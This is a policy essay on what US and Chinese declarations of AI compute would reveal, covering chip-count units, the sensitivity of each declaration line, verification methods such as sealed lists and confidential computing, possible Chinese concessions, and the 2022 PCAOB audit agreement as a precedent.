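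Comparing single sites matters because developers train their largest models on many closely connected chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. They estimated the site's electrical capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

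Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data center, also in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Those chips would provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger.

The gap between the largest sites is likely to grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the record would be about 5 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, and Horinger would have fallen from 7% of the record to 3%.

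### Electricity and the quality of models

China's clearest advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap. The United States has more trouble powering its data centers, and a June 2026 Carnegie Endowment report called the US lead fragile because of grid limits, permitting rules and political opposition.

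But Huawei's chips need much more power for the same work. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's 384-chip system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable equipment. Some of China's extra electricity therefore only makes up for weaker chips, and spare power stations cannot replace chips China doesn't have. The inefficiency also makes Chinese data centers easier to find from space, because they need more cooling for the same amount of compute.

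China has looked much closer in model performance. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on Arena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer, and ByteDance's best scored 1,464, according to The Next Web (2026). On a standard chess-style scale, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Commentators often call this a gap of 2.7%, and Fudan University in Shanghai used that figure to argue that the gap had narrowed sharply, but the percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

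The gap may have widened since. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. He pointed to export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

### The same chips in five units

Suppose a Chinese company owns 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips and an American company owns 100,000 Nvidia B300s. Epoch puts the price of a B300 at roughly $40,000 and assumes about $20,000 for the 950DT. Its figures for the two chips give these totals:

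| Unit | Chinese company | American company | Chinese total as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 200,000 | 100,000 | 200% |
| Purchase price | $4 billion | $4 billion | 100% |
| Memory bandwidth, in terabytes per second | 800,000 | 800,000 | 100% |
| H100-equivalents | about 100,000 | about 250,000 | 40% |
| 4-bit operations, in petaflops | 400,000 | 1,350,000 | 30% |

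All of these rows are correct. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves in and out of memory, often limits how fast a model can write its answers. Raw operations matter more for training and for reading long prompts. A Chinese negotiator could therefore cite the same chips to claim parity that an American one cited to claim a lead of more than 3 to 1. In practice the Chinese company would probably do worse than the table suggests, because Nvidia's more mature software gets more work out of each chip.

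The choice of unit affects real totals too. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, ChinaTalk's total for China would rise from 2.8 million to about 4.1 million, though a fair comparison would require recounting American chips the same way. Epoch has begun publishing an index that accounts for memory and connections between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

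Huawei's actual output for 2026 is smaller than Nvidia's by every available measure. It is about a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips, the measure most favorable to Huawei.

### How much chip counts say about strength

Better algorithms can partly replace chips by letting a developer train an equally good model with less computing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

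China already has enough chips for a training run of that size. Horinger's operating chips can perform about 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. At a fifth of that speed, which allows for slower 16-bit calculations and idle time, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. So the 14-to-1 gap between the two sides' largest sites does not by itself prevent China from training a model on the scale of those Kaplan describes.

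But a final training run uses only part of a company's compute. The company also needs chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and to serve customers. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If discovering better algorithms takes many experiments, the side with more chips will tend to discover them first. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. China's 2.8 million was not far below that, but many more companies shared it.

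This helps reconcile Kaplan's statement with Anthropic's policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, which warns that China could catch up using American compute. Chinese executives also seem to think chips matter. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have spoken publicly about shortages, according to the Hudson Institute. These companies have already revealed that China is behind, so keeping compute secret can hide only the details.

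How much the gap matters also depends on whether new methods spread. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year and the improvements reached China immediately, a Chinese company with an eighth of an American rival's compute could match the rival's current model in about two years. If the American company kept its methods secret, the Chinese company would have to find its own.

Kaplan's statement makes declarations harder to interpret. The same declared stock of 100,000 chips would represent more capability each year, so a fixed limit on chips would gradually become less restrictive. The statement also weakens estimates, such as ChinaTalk's second, that infer a country's compute from the quality of its models. If outsiders overestimated how much compute Anthropic used, they may also be overestimating how much Chinese companies use.

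China may also want its compute mainly for using AI widely. In testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026) argued that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. If wide use is their main goal, a count of chips suited to running models would be a better measure of China's strength than the size of its largest training site. The gap could still be large, since serving hundreds of millions of people takes a great deal of compute.

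### If Beijing expects to catch up

A government's motive for secrecy depends on the gap it expects as well as the gap it has now. Hart reports that China's industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaflops (9.8 million petaflops) of AI computing capacity by 2030. If this target and the figure in the government speech use the same definition, China's capacity would grow about sixfold in five years, or 44% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. China could therefore meet its target and still fall further behind, unless growth elsewhere slows sharply.

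Chinese leaders may be more optimistic than this arithmetic warrants, perhaps because they expect power shortages to hold back American data centers or Chinese memory production to grow faster than Epoch predicts. If so, they have a strong reason to keep their plans secret for a few years. Suppose they expect to catch up in four years, and a new American export control takes two years to have much effect. A declaration now that revealed where China's memory would come from would give Washington time to cut off the supply. If China made the same declaration three years from now, only one year would remain, which is too short for a new control to stop it from catching up.

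Expecting to catch up therefore gives China a reason to delay disclosure, but not necessarily to refuse it forever. It may have had the same reason for delay while it was building its missile silos. China might accept an agreement that began with rough national totals and required details of suppliers and new factories only later.

If Beijing expects the gap to widen, waiting will not make disclosure any safer. China would still have reason to hide its remaining routes to foreign chips, with no obvious end date, and its falling share of the world's compute could make it more secretive about its suppliers. But that decline could also make it more interested in a deal, because it would gain more from an agreement that limited the American side and its bargaining position would weaken the longer it waited.

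## What each line of a compute declaration would reveal

Whether China expects to catch up or fall further behind, disclosing some facts about its chips would hurt it more than disclosing others. A draft declaration might have six lines: the total number of AI chips, their types and makers, the sites that house them, their owners, their utilization (how much of the chips' capacity is used) and any large training runs. Most of these items already appear in published proposals. Of the eight proposals from 2024 and 2025 that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included a registry of chip locations, six included tracking of chip production, and five included reports on how organizations use their compute.

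If each government sent its declaration to the other, the main losses would be roughly these:

| Line | What China would lose | What the United States would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Total chips | Cover for smuggled chips; doubt about the size of the gap | Little, since analysts can already estimate it |
| Types and makers | Factory output, and which foreign chips and parts still get in | Numbers of the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves |
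| Sites | Smaller, hidden or military sites | The same, and its largest sites are more valuable targets |
| Owners | Names of buyers and their foreign partners | Holdings of military and intelligence agencies |
| Utilization | How well its chips work in practice | How companies divide compute between research and customers |
| Large training runs | The timing and scale of new models | How little compute its best models need |

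### The total, and what subtraction reveals

Suppose a state declares only its total, 1,000,000 chips, each as powerful as an H100. Its rival already knows that the state's own factories made 500,000 of them and that it legally imported another 300,000. The remaining 200,000 are unexplained, which gives the rival a good idea of how many chips the state smuggled.

In practice, errors in the rival's own figures protect the declaring state. If the domestic figure could be wrong by 100,000 in either direction and the import figure by 30,000, the number of unexplained chips could be anywhere from 70,000 to 330,000, which would still be evidence of smuggling. If the domestic figure could be wrong by 200,000, the range would include zero and the total would not prove any smuggling. American forecasts of Huawei's output in 2026 differ by more than a factor of two, so for now China could probably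 publish a bare total without proving much about smuggling. But it could not take the number back, and an old total would reveal more whenever American estimates improved.

China would also confirm how far behind it is. This is probably a smaller loss, because the government seems to have published a national figure already and Chinese executives talk openly about shortages. The United States would reveal the size of its lead, which might prompt China to build faster, but outsiders already know the lead is large.

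The declaring state could avoid embarrassment by declaring 800,000 chips, which would match the rival's records exactly. The rival would then have to find 200,000 chips that appear in neither the declaration nor its own records. Verifiers therefore also need to subtract the chips they can trace from the total. Koopmanschap and Barten do this for the whole world, starting with the 4.5 million frontier chips that Epoch AI had not traced to a named company. They think investigators could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding. A declaration that made this subtraction impossible would protect China's smugglers, but it would also remove one of the few ways to put an upper limit on hidden compute.

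### How wide a reporting band would have to be

A state could report a range instead of an exact number. In the example, the range has to include both 800,000 and the true total of 1,000,000, because otherwise the rival can rule out the innocent explanation, so it must be at least 200,000 wide. But the state cannot choose its own range, because a rival who received a report of "800,000 to 1,000,000" would wonder why it started at 800,000.

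An agreement would have to fix the bands in advance, so whether they protected a state's secret would depend partly on luck. With bands of 400,000, counted up from zero, the state would report 800,000 to 1,200,000 chips and its secret would be safe. With bands of 500,000, it would report 1,000,000 to 1,500,000, and the rival would know that at least 200,000 chips were unexplained. The wider band reveals more in this case because its lower edge happens to be higher.

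If the edges fall at random, a band that is *w* chips wide completely hides *r* unexplained chips with probability 1 − *r*/*w*, as long as *w* is at least as large as *r*. For 200,000 unexplained chips, this gives:

| Width of the band | Chance that it hides all 200,000 |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0% |
| 400,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% |
| 2,000,000 | 90% |

For a 90% chance of keeping the secret, the width of the band has to be ten times the number of smuggled chips and twice the state's entire stock. A band that wide can also make the state look worse than it is. If it reported "zero to 2,000,000", a hostile official could point out that up to 1,200,000 of its chips might be illegal.

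The band also makes cheating harder to detect. Suppose inspectors visit every declared site and count 800,000 chips. They would know that 200,000 were missing if the state had declared exactly 1,000,000, but they would find no discrepancy if it had declared a band of zero to 2,000,000.

How much this matters depends on the rule inspectors are enforcing. At a fifth of their full 8-bit speed, 200,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks, enough for a frontier-scale training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which the same chips could complete in three and a half hours. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That limit makes sense, because 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.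 Reporting bands hundreds of thousands of chips wide would be useless for enforcing it, but they could work for a much looser agreement, such as one capping each country at 20 million chips.

### Types, makers and owners

The second line of the declaration, a list of chip types, would be more damaging to China than the first, because other countries would no longer need to subtract estimated domestic output from a total to infer what China had imported. Listing a type that Washington had never licensed for sale to China would be close to admitting that China had evaded US export controls. A list by maker would also remove the uncertainty about domestic output that makes declaring only a total fairly safe.

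Two such lists, a year apart, would reveal how much China's factories produce. If China declared 500,000 domestic chips one year and 900,000 the next, its factories must have delivered at least 400,000, and more if owners had scrapped some old ones. American analysts could then estimate where the parts came from. If they thought China's memory makers could supply only 150,000 of the new chips, the other 250,000 must have used slower memory, or foreign memory that had been stockpiled or smuggled. Washington would learn which of its export controls were working, and roughly how many chips it could stop China from making by closing the remaining gaps.

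A list of individual chips would expose even more. Baker and colleagues say a declaration does not strictly need such a list, although it would make verification easier. If the manufacturer kept a record of who first bought each chip, investigators could use serial numbers to follow the chips from that buyer to the smuggler. The owners' names would also help them trace the chips back from the companies that now hold them. Washington could add those companies to its trade blacklists, question their suppliers and prosecute any middlemen it could reach.

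China could reveal less by declaring only the chips that Chinese organizations own and keep in China. It would then not have to name the foreign data centers that rent to those organizations. But this would leave out more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and American negotiators would probably object.

The United States would lose much less from these lines. Nvidia reports its sales to investors, and analysts have traced most of the world's frontier chips to their owners. Google and Amazon might not want to reveal how many of their own custom chips they have, and American intelligence agencies would surely resist listing theirs. China could also look for weak points among American suppliers, but the most important ones, such as TSMC in Taiwan, are already well known.

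### Why a data center is not a missile

The nuclear argument is mostly about location, and the comparison with compute is weakest there because a large data center is hard to hide. A study cited by Koopmanschap and Barten estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for an intelligence agency to examine every one.

Smaller sites are harder to find. A facility with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter container. One researcher trained software to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. Deliberate concealment makes the search harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think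 it would be difficult to hide one at the top of that range. The United States would learn something new from a declaration of hidden sites, or of any sites that serve the military.

The United States might use that information to attack. In March 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If one state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical strikes on data centers. They argued that the leading AI powers were already in roughly this position.

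A list of sites would make the threat easier to carry out. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could protect declared sites with deterrence and shielding. But they also cite the sabotage proposal and include cyberattacks and physical attacks among the possible penalties for breaking an agreement. They note that knowing where the clusters are could help with enforcement. They hope the prospect of such attacks would deter violations and that the attacks would never happen. A Chinese official could still reasonably conclude that a list of sites to inspect could also be used to choose bombing targets.

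However, secrecy protects compute less well than it protects missiles. In the earlier example, a country that hid five of its 20 missiles could be sure of retaliating, but a country that hid a quarter of its chips would keep only a quarter of its computing power after an attack. An attacker must destroy nearly every missile to be safe from retaliation, but it could delay an AI project for months by wrecking one building or corrupting one training run. A hacker might not need the address. The operator's name and the type of chip, which are on other lines of the declaration, might be more useful.

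More importantly, if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, China could still retaliate with its nuclear and conventional weapons, so it does not need hidden chips to deter such an attack. China could lose that ability to retaliate if AI became good enough to find its submarines and mobile launchers. The superintelligence agreement lists AI that undermines nuclear deterrence among its reasons for a halt. But hiding Chinese data centers would not stop American AI from finding China's submarines and launchers.

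A shared list would also carry risks for the United States. Its largest site is far bigger than any in China, so a single successful Chinese attack could do far more damage than a single American one.

In one respect, though, China has more reason to be careful about chips than about missiles. The United States could use a list of chip suppliers against China by changing a regulation, while using a map of missile sites would require starting a nuclear war. China would therefore find it harder to believe a US promise not to use the list.

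### Utilization, training runs and the leader's secrets

The last two lines concern how the chips are used. Utilization would show how large the gap is in practice. Suppose one country has 1,000,000 chips and uses 25% of their capacity, while another has 5,000,000 of the same chips and uses 40%. The second country has 5 times as many chips but does 8 times as much computing. Low Chinese utilization might also point to poor software, or to chips that sit idle because they don't work well together. American companies would object to a detailed report because it would show competitors how much compute they use for research and how much for customers.

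Verifiers need this information to rule out secret training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a record of what its chips have done, verifiers check the record, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

The method has to be very precise. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 99% of them, 720,000 are unaccounted for. At a fifth of full 8-bit speed, that is enough for about 10²⁴ operations, the largest new training run the superintelligence agreement would allow. So an agreement that strict would need utilization records accurate to better than 1%, and records that detailed could reveal a lot about a company's research.

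A report on training runs would hurt the leader most. Chinese companies have already published much of what it would contain. DeepSeek has released the weights of many of its models, and the superintelligence agreement puts the training compute of one of them, DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. American companies tend to keep the weights and training compute of their best models secret. Suppose an American model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is better than a Chinese model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶. Chinese engineers would learn from an honest declaration that a method at least three times as efficient exists and is worth looking for, though they would still have to find it.

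Anthropic, a leading developer, has shown that it takes this risk seriously. In 2026 it gave METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

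Anthropic is a company, so its redactions aren't direct evidence of what the US government would agree to declare, and outsiders don't know how much of the missing evidence concerned compute. But Anthropic keeps secrets because it fears that weaker rivals will copy what they see, which is nearly the reverse of China's fear that a stronger rival will attack what it sees. A warhead count or a missile's location gives a rival almost nothing to copy. With AI, there is more to copy, so transparency could favor the weaker side by helping it catch up.

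### Is ownership really less sensitive than use?

Baker and colleagues consider declarations of ownership less sensitive than declarations of use, so they would make it optional to use technology that hides ownership data from the verifier.

Two hypothetical companies illustrate when this ranking holds. It holds for an American company that owns 500,000 legally purchased chips and keeps its best model secret. If the company declares its chips, competitors learn roughly what analysts had already told them, but if it declares its training methods without protection, it could lose its lead. The ranking fails for a Chinese company that owns 50,000 smuggled chips and has already published its model's weights. This company would reveal little new by declaring what it trained, but it could lose its supplier and end up on an American blacklist if it declared its chips.

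Export controls can therefore reverse the ranking for China, making ownership of chips more sensitive than their use, and the proposals ask about ownership more often. But use remains sensitive for Chinese companies that keep their best models secret, and for the armed forces, which would not want to report what they do with AI. Reports on use can also expose ownership, since a record of a training run may list the chips used. The reversal also depends on American policy, because Chinese companies would have less to hide if Washington relaxed its controls or offered an amnesty for past purchases.

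A declaration should therefore protect both the information about how chips are used and the lists of chips, makers and owners. American companies would want the strongest protection for the information about use, while China would want it for the lists, which existing proposals treat as the easy part.

### Thresholds and delays

A country could reveal less by reporting only large holdings. A threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents per site would reveal little new about China, because satellites can usually find sites of that size. But the 200,000 smuggled chips in the example could be split among 21 sites just below the threshold, and none of them would appear in the declaration.

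*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large training run, and that verifiers may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers. This makes a high threshold better suited to a first agreement meant to build confidence than to one meant to stop a determined cheater.

A delay protects some lines much better than others. If China's compute grew by 44% a year, the rate implied by its target for 2030, a two-year-old total would be a little under half the current one. The same delay would also make a report on training runs much less useful to competitors. It would do little to hide sites, because the buildings would still be there. It would not fully protect smugglers either, since prosecutors can bring cases years after a sale and a supplier may still be using the same route.

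### Confidential reports and neutral recipients

China has accepted confidential reporting before. Under the border agreements of the 1990s, it gave Russia and three other neighbors military figures that none of them may publish. But confidentiality would not protect China from the US government, its main worry, which would receive the compute declaration. Even if an agreement forbade American officials to use the declaration in export-control cases, they would still know its contents and could look for the same facts elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman find that it is hard for a monitoring state to make a convincing promise not to use what it learns.

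A committee of Britain's House of Commons is testing whether Anthropic will accept confidential disclosure. In November 2026 it asked the company for METR's unredacted report. Pip White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4 and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in a reply under the same title that day, recognized the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material. He said this did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by December 11. Anthropic had already shared the evidence with one outside organization, so its objection seems to depend on who receives the information as well as on whether it becomes public.

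A neutral recipient could help both governments by collecting China's declaration and American records of chip sales, subtracting one from the other, and telling each side only whether the other was below an agreed limit. China already accepts inspections by international bodies at chemical plants and civilian nuclear sites. But the recipient would hold a list of smuggling routes that American intelligence agencies would want, so China would have to trust it to keep the list secure as well as to stay neutral.

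The United States would have to trust conclusions it could not check. METR's arrangement with Anthropic suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material. This let readers know how much they were taking on trust.

That amount can vary a lot. In an earlier pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk of AI agents inside the companies operating out of control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The November assessment dealt with the speed of research, which is closer to what competitors want to know. A neutral body might likewise get good access to some lines of a compute declaration and very little to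 others.

### Checks that keep the data sealed

A more ambitious solution is a check that confirms a fact without showing the data behind it. One version uses a feature of some AI chips called Confidential Computing. Both sides read and approve a short program, then each supplies its data in encrypted form. The hardware lets only that program use the data, and the chip issues a digitally signed result, which can be as short as "pass" or "fail". For example, China could supply its list of chips, and the United States would learn only whether the total was below 3 million.

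Even one-word answers can reveal too much if there are enough of them. The United States could ask whether the total was above 1.5 million, then, if not, whether it was above 750,000, and keep halving the range. Twenty such questions are enough to identify any whole number up to about a million exactly. The agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as what the answers contain.

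Another version relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a company first commits to a particular model and can then prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. The overhead is still high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. A company that proved a random 1% of its answers would therefore nearly double the computation it uses.

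FlashProve would help with declarations of use, where the American side has the most to protect, but it cannot show how many chips a country owns. More generally, no calculation on declared data can prove that the data are complete.

A chip could show roughly where it is by answering messages from several servers around the world, because the time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. That may be enough to show which country it is in without giving an address. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake its location. China would also object that a smuggled American chip with this feature would reveal that it was in China.

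A sealed list would suit China better. China would write down every site, combine each entry with a random number so that nobody could guess the entry from its fingerprint, and compute a digital fingerprint of the result. It would hand over only the fingerprints. If it later changed an entry, the fingerprint would no longer match. Inspectors would choose some fingerprints at random, and China would reveal those entries and let inspectors visit the sites. If the list had 50 entries and five were false, inspectors who opened ten would have a 69% chance of finding at least one false entry, while the other 40 stayed sealed.

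The same list could expose an omission. If American satellites spotted a suspicious building, the United States could ask China to show which fingerprint belonged to it. If China could not, it had left the building off the list. The United States has to find the building first, so this test works well for a large campus and badly for a few hundred chips in the back of a warehouse.

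## What China might want in exchange for openness

Sealed checks would reduce the harm a declaration does to China but not eliminate it, so Beijing would probably want something in return. A trade can work if each side values what it gets more than what it gives up. Suppose a declaration would do China 4 units of harm, and the United States offers a concession worth 10 units to China. If the concession does the United States 3 units of harm and the information is worth 5 units to it, China gains 6 units overall and the United States gains 2, so both should accept.

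Nobody can measure these values precisely, but the reason the information is worth 5 to the United States matters a lot. If American officials want to close smuggling routes, most of their gain is China's loss, so the more valuable the information is, the more China will want in return. If they want to check that China is respecting an agreed limit, or to avoid preparing for a larger Chinese build-up than the real one, China loses much less. A believable restriction on how Washington uses a declaration could therefore help a deal as much as a bigger concession.

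### Requests, and who has made them

No Chinese official seems to have said publicly what China would want in return for declaring its chips. Chinese scholars have raised some of the likely requests, and others are guesses based on what China has lost.

Looser chip controls are the most obvious request. In Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at the university's AI governance center describe chips as the most practical and easily checked test of sincerity in AI talks. But they think China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. In May 2026, Reuters reported that Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. Together, those chips could provide more than a quarter as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates China uses in total. The US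 government would receive a share of the revenue, and the chips had to be tested on American soil, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. Few H200s have reached mainland China, so Beijing may see little value in an offer that Washington considers generous.

China might also ask for access to overseas data centers, which the American rule of November 19 restricted. Washington could license a Chinese company to rent chips abroad on the condition that the data center's operator report how many the company used. The reports would stop if the access did, so neither side would have to trust the other for long.

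In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security-studies center at Tsinghua University, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Removing companies already on a blacklist would go further, but the United States has bargained over its blacklist before. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, it suspended for a year its rule extending the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, and China suspended new limits on its rare-earth exports in return.

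An amnesty for past chip purchases could be very valuable to China, but asking for one would come close to admitting that Chinese companies hold smuggled chips. A general rule would avoid this problem by letting any owner in any country register, without penalty, the chips it held on a certain date. The date would have to be in the past, or buyers would rush to smuggle more. Even then, some buyers would expect a second amnesty.

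China would probably also want private American companies to declare their chips, because those companies own most of the world's AI compute. Beijing can order Chinese companies to report, but Washington would probably need a new law to require the same of American ones. Without that law, China could give official figures and receive only estimates that are already available online.

Recognition as an equal would be easier for the United States to grant. The Fudan researchers interpret Treasury Secretary Bessent's phrase "the two AI superpowers" as the first public American acknowledgment that China is a peer competitor. Bessent also said that China was "substantially behind us". A public declaration showing an American lead of 7 to 1 would support the second remark, so China might want a public statement that the two countries are equals while keeping the numbers confidential.

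Chinese institutions have also asked for access to American AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected organizations. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) says Chinese officials also tried to get access and failed.

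| Possible request | Who has voiced it | Could Washington take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Looser chip controls | Researchers at Fudan University | Future sales, but not chips already delivered |
| Overseas data centers | Nobody publicly, as a price for openness | Yes, quickly |
| Relief from blacklists | Xiao, who asks only for a pause in new measures before talks | Yes, quickly |
| Amnesty for past purchases | Nobody publicly | With difficulty, if it is in a law |
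| Declarations by US companies | Nobody publicly, but it fits China's demands for equal rules | No, since China would keep the numbers |
| Recognition as an equal | Researchers at Fudan University welcome it | Yes, in a sentence |
| Access to American models | Chinese officials and a think tank | Yes, quickly |

### Audit papers and the threat of delisting

A country can also make a concession by withdrawing a threat, which requires it to give up very little. The United States used such a threat to end a long dispute over the accounts of Chinese companies listed in New York. Companies that sell shares in the United States need an outside auditor, and since 2002 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body created by Congress, has inspected those auditors. Its inspectors read the audit papers, the auditors' records of what they checked and found.

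Most countries agreed to these inspections, but China did not. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022), Chinese rules issued in 2009 limited foreign access to audit papers on national security grounds. The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the American board found its access inadequate, and the effort stalled.

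China's chief securities regulator, however, said in June 2020 that China had never stopped companies from giving audit papers to foreign regulators, and his agency said it had been proposing joint inspections since 2019, according to Caixin Global's *China urges frank dialogue on cross border audit reviews* (2020).

Later in 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the board could not fully inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. The first bans could have come in 2024, and the Senate passed a bill to bring them forward by a year. The threat covered more than 160 companies worth about $1.5 trillion, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* (2022).

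On August 26, 2022, the two sides signed an agreement. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the signing lists three terms:

- The board alone chooses which firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors can see complete audit papers and keep the information they need.
- They can directly question anyone who worked on the audits.

In the Chinese account, Chinese officials had a larger role, since they would obtain and hand over the documents and take part in interviews, while the Americans would work from Hong Kong. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022), a Chinese official also said the agreement rested on "equivalence", so regulators from each country could inspect firms in the other. This right had little value to China, because American companies rarely list there, but it let Beijing present the deal as equal. Neither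 government published the text, reportedly at China's request, which made the deal easier for both to defend.

Under the agreement, auditors could not withhold or black out anything in their papers. Inspectors could view some restricted information, such as personal data, but could not take it away. Davis Polk noted that draft Chinese rules made the listed companies mainly responsible for protecting sensitive information, so they would help decide whether the material they gave their auditors contained state secrets. A company might therefore have kept a secret out of the file before inspectors saw it.

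China could also protect its most sensitive companies by withdrawing them from the New York Stock Exchange. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave.

### What the inspectors got

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn, according to its *FACT SHEET* (2022) of December 15. They inspected eight audits at two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong, and deliberately included kinds that China had previously kept from them, such as audits of large state-owned companies. China gave them everything they asked for and delivered two batches of documents on time. This was the first time Beijing had let audit records leave the mainland for inspection, according to Yiu's *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms’ audit records*. The PCAOB then withdrew its finding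 that China was obstructing it, which removed the immediate threat of delisting.

China kept cooperating even after the inspections embarrassed the auditors. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, and said that first inspections in other countries had produced similar results. In November 2023, it fined three China-based firms a total of $7.9 million. *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB’s Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms* (Williams, 2023) called the fines the board's highest ever against firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. *Statement on PCAOB Enforcement Actions Regarding China-based Firms* (Gensler, 2023), issued the same day by the head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, confirmed that the board's access had held for a second year.

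Some Americans still doubt that the access is complete. Senator Rick Scott's office complained in a letter that the agreement let the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some categories of information. In February 2026 Gensler's successor, Paul Atkins, told senators that the board's new members would check whether access was "robust", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) mentioned suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

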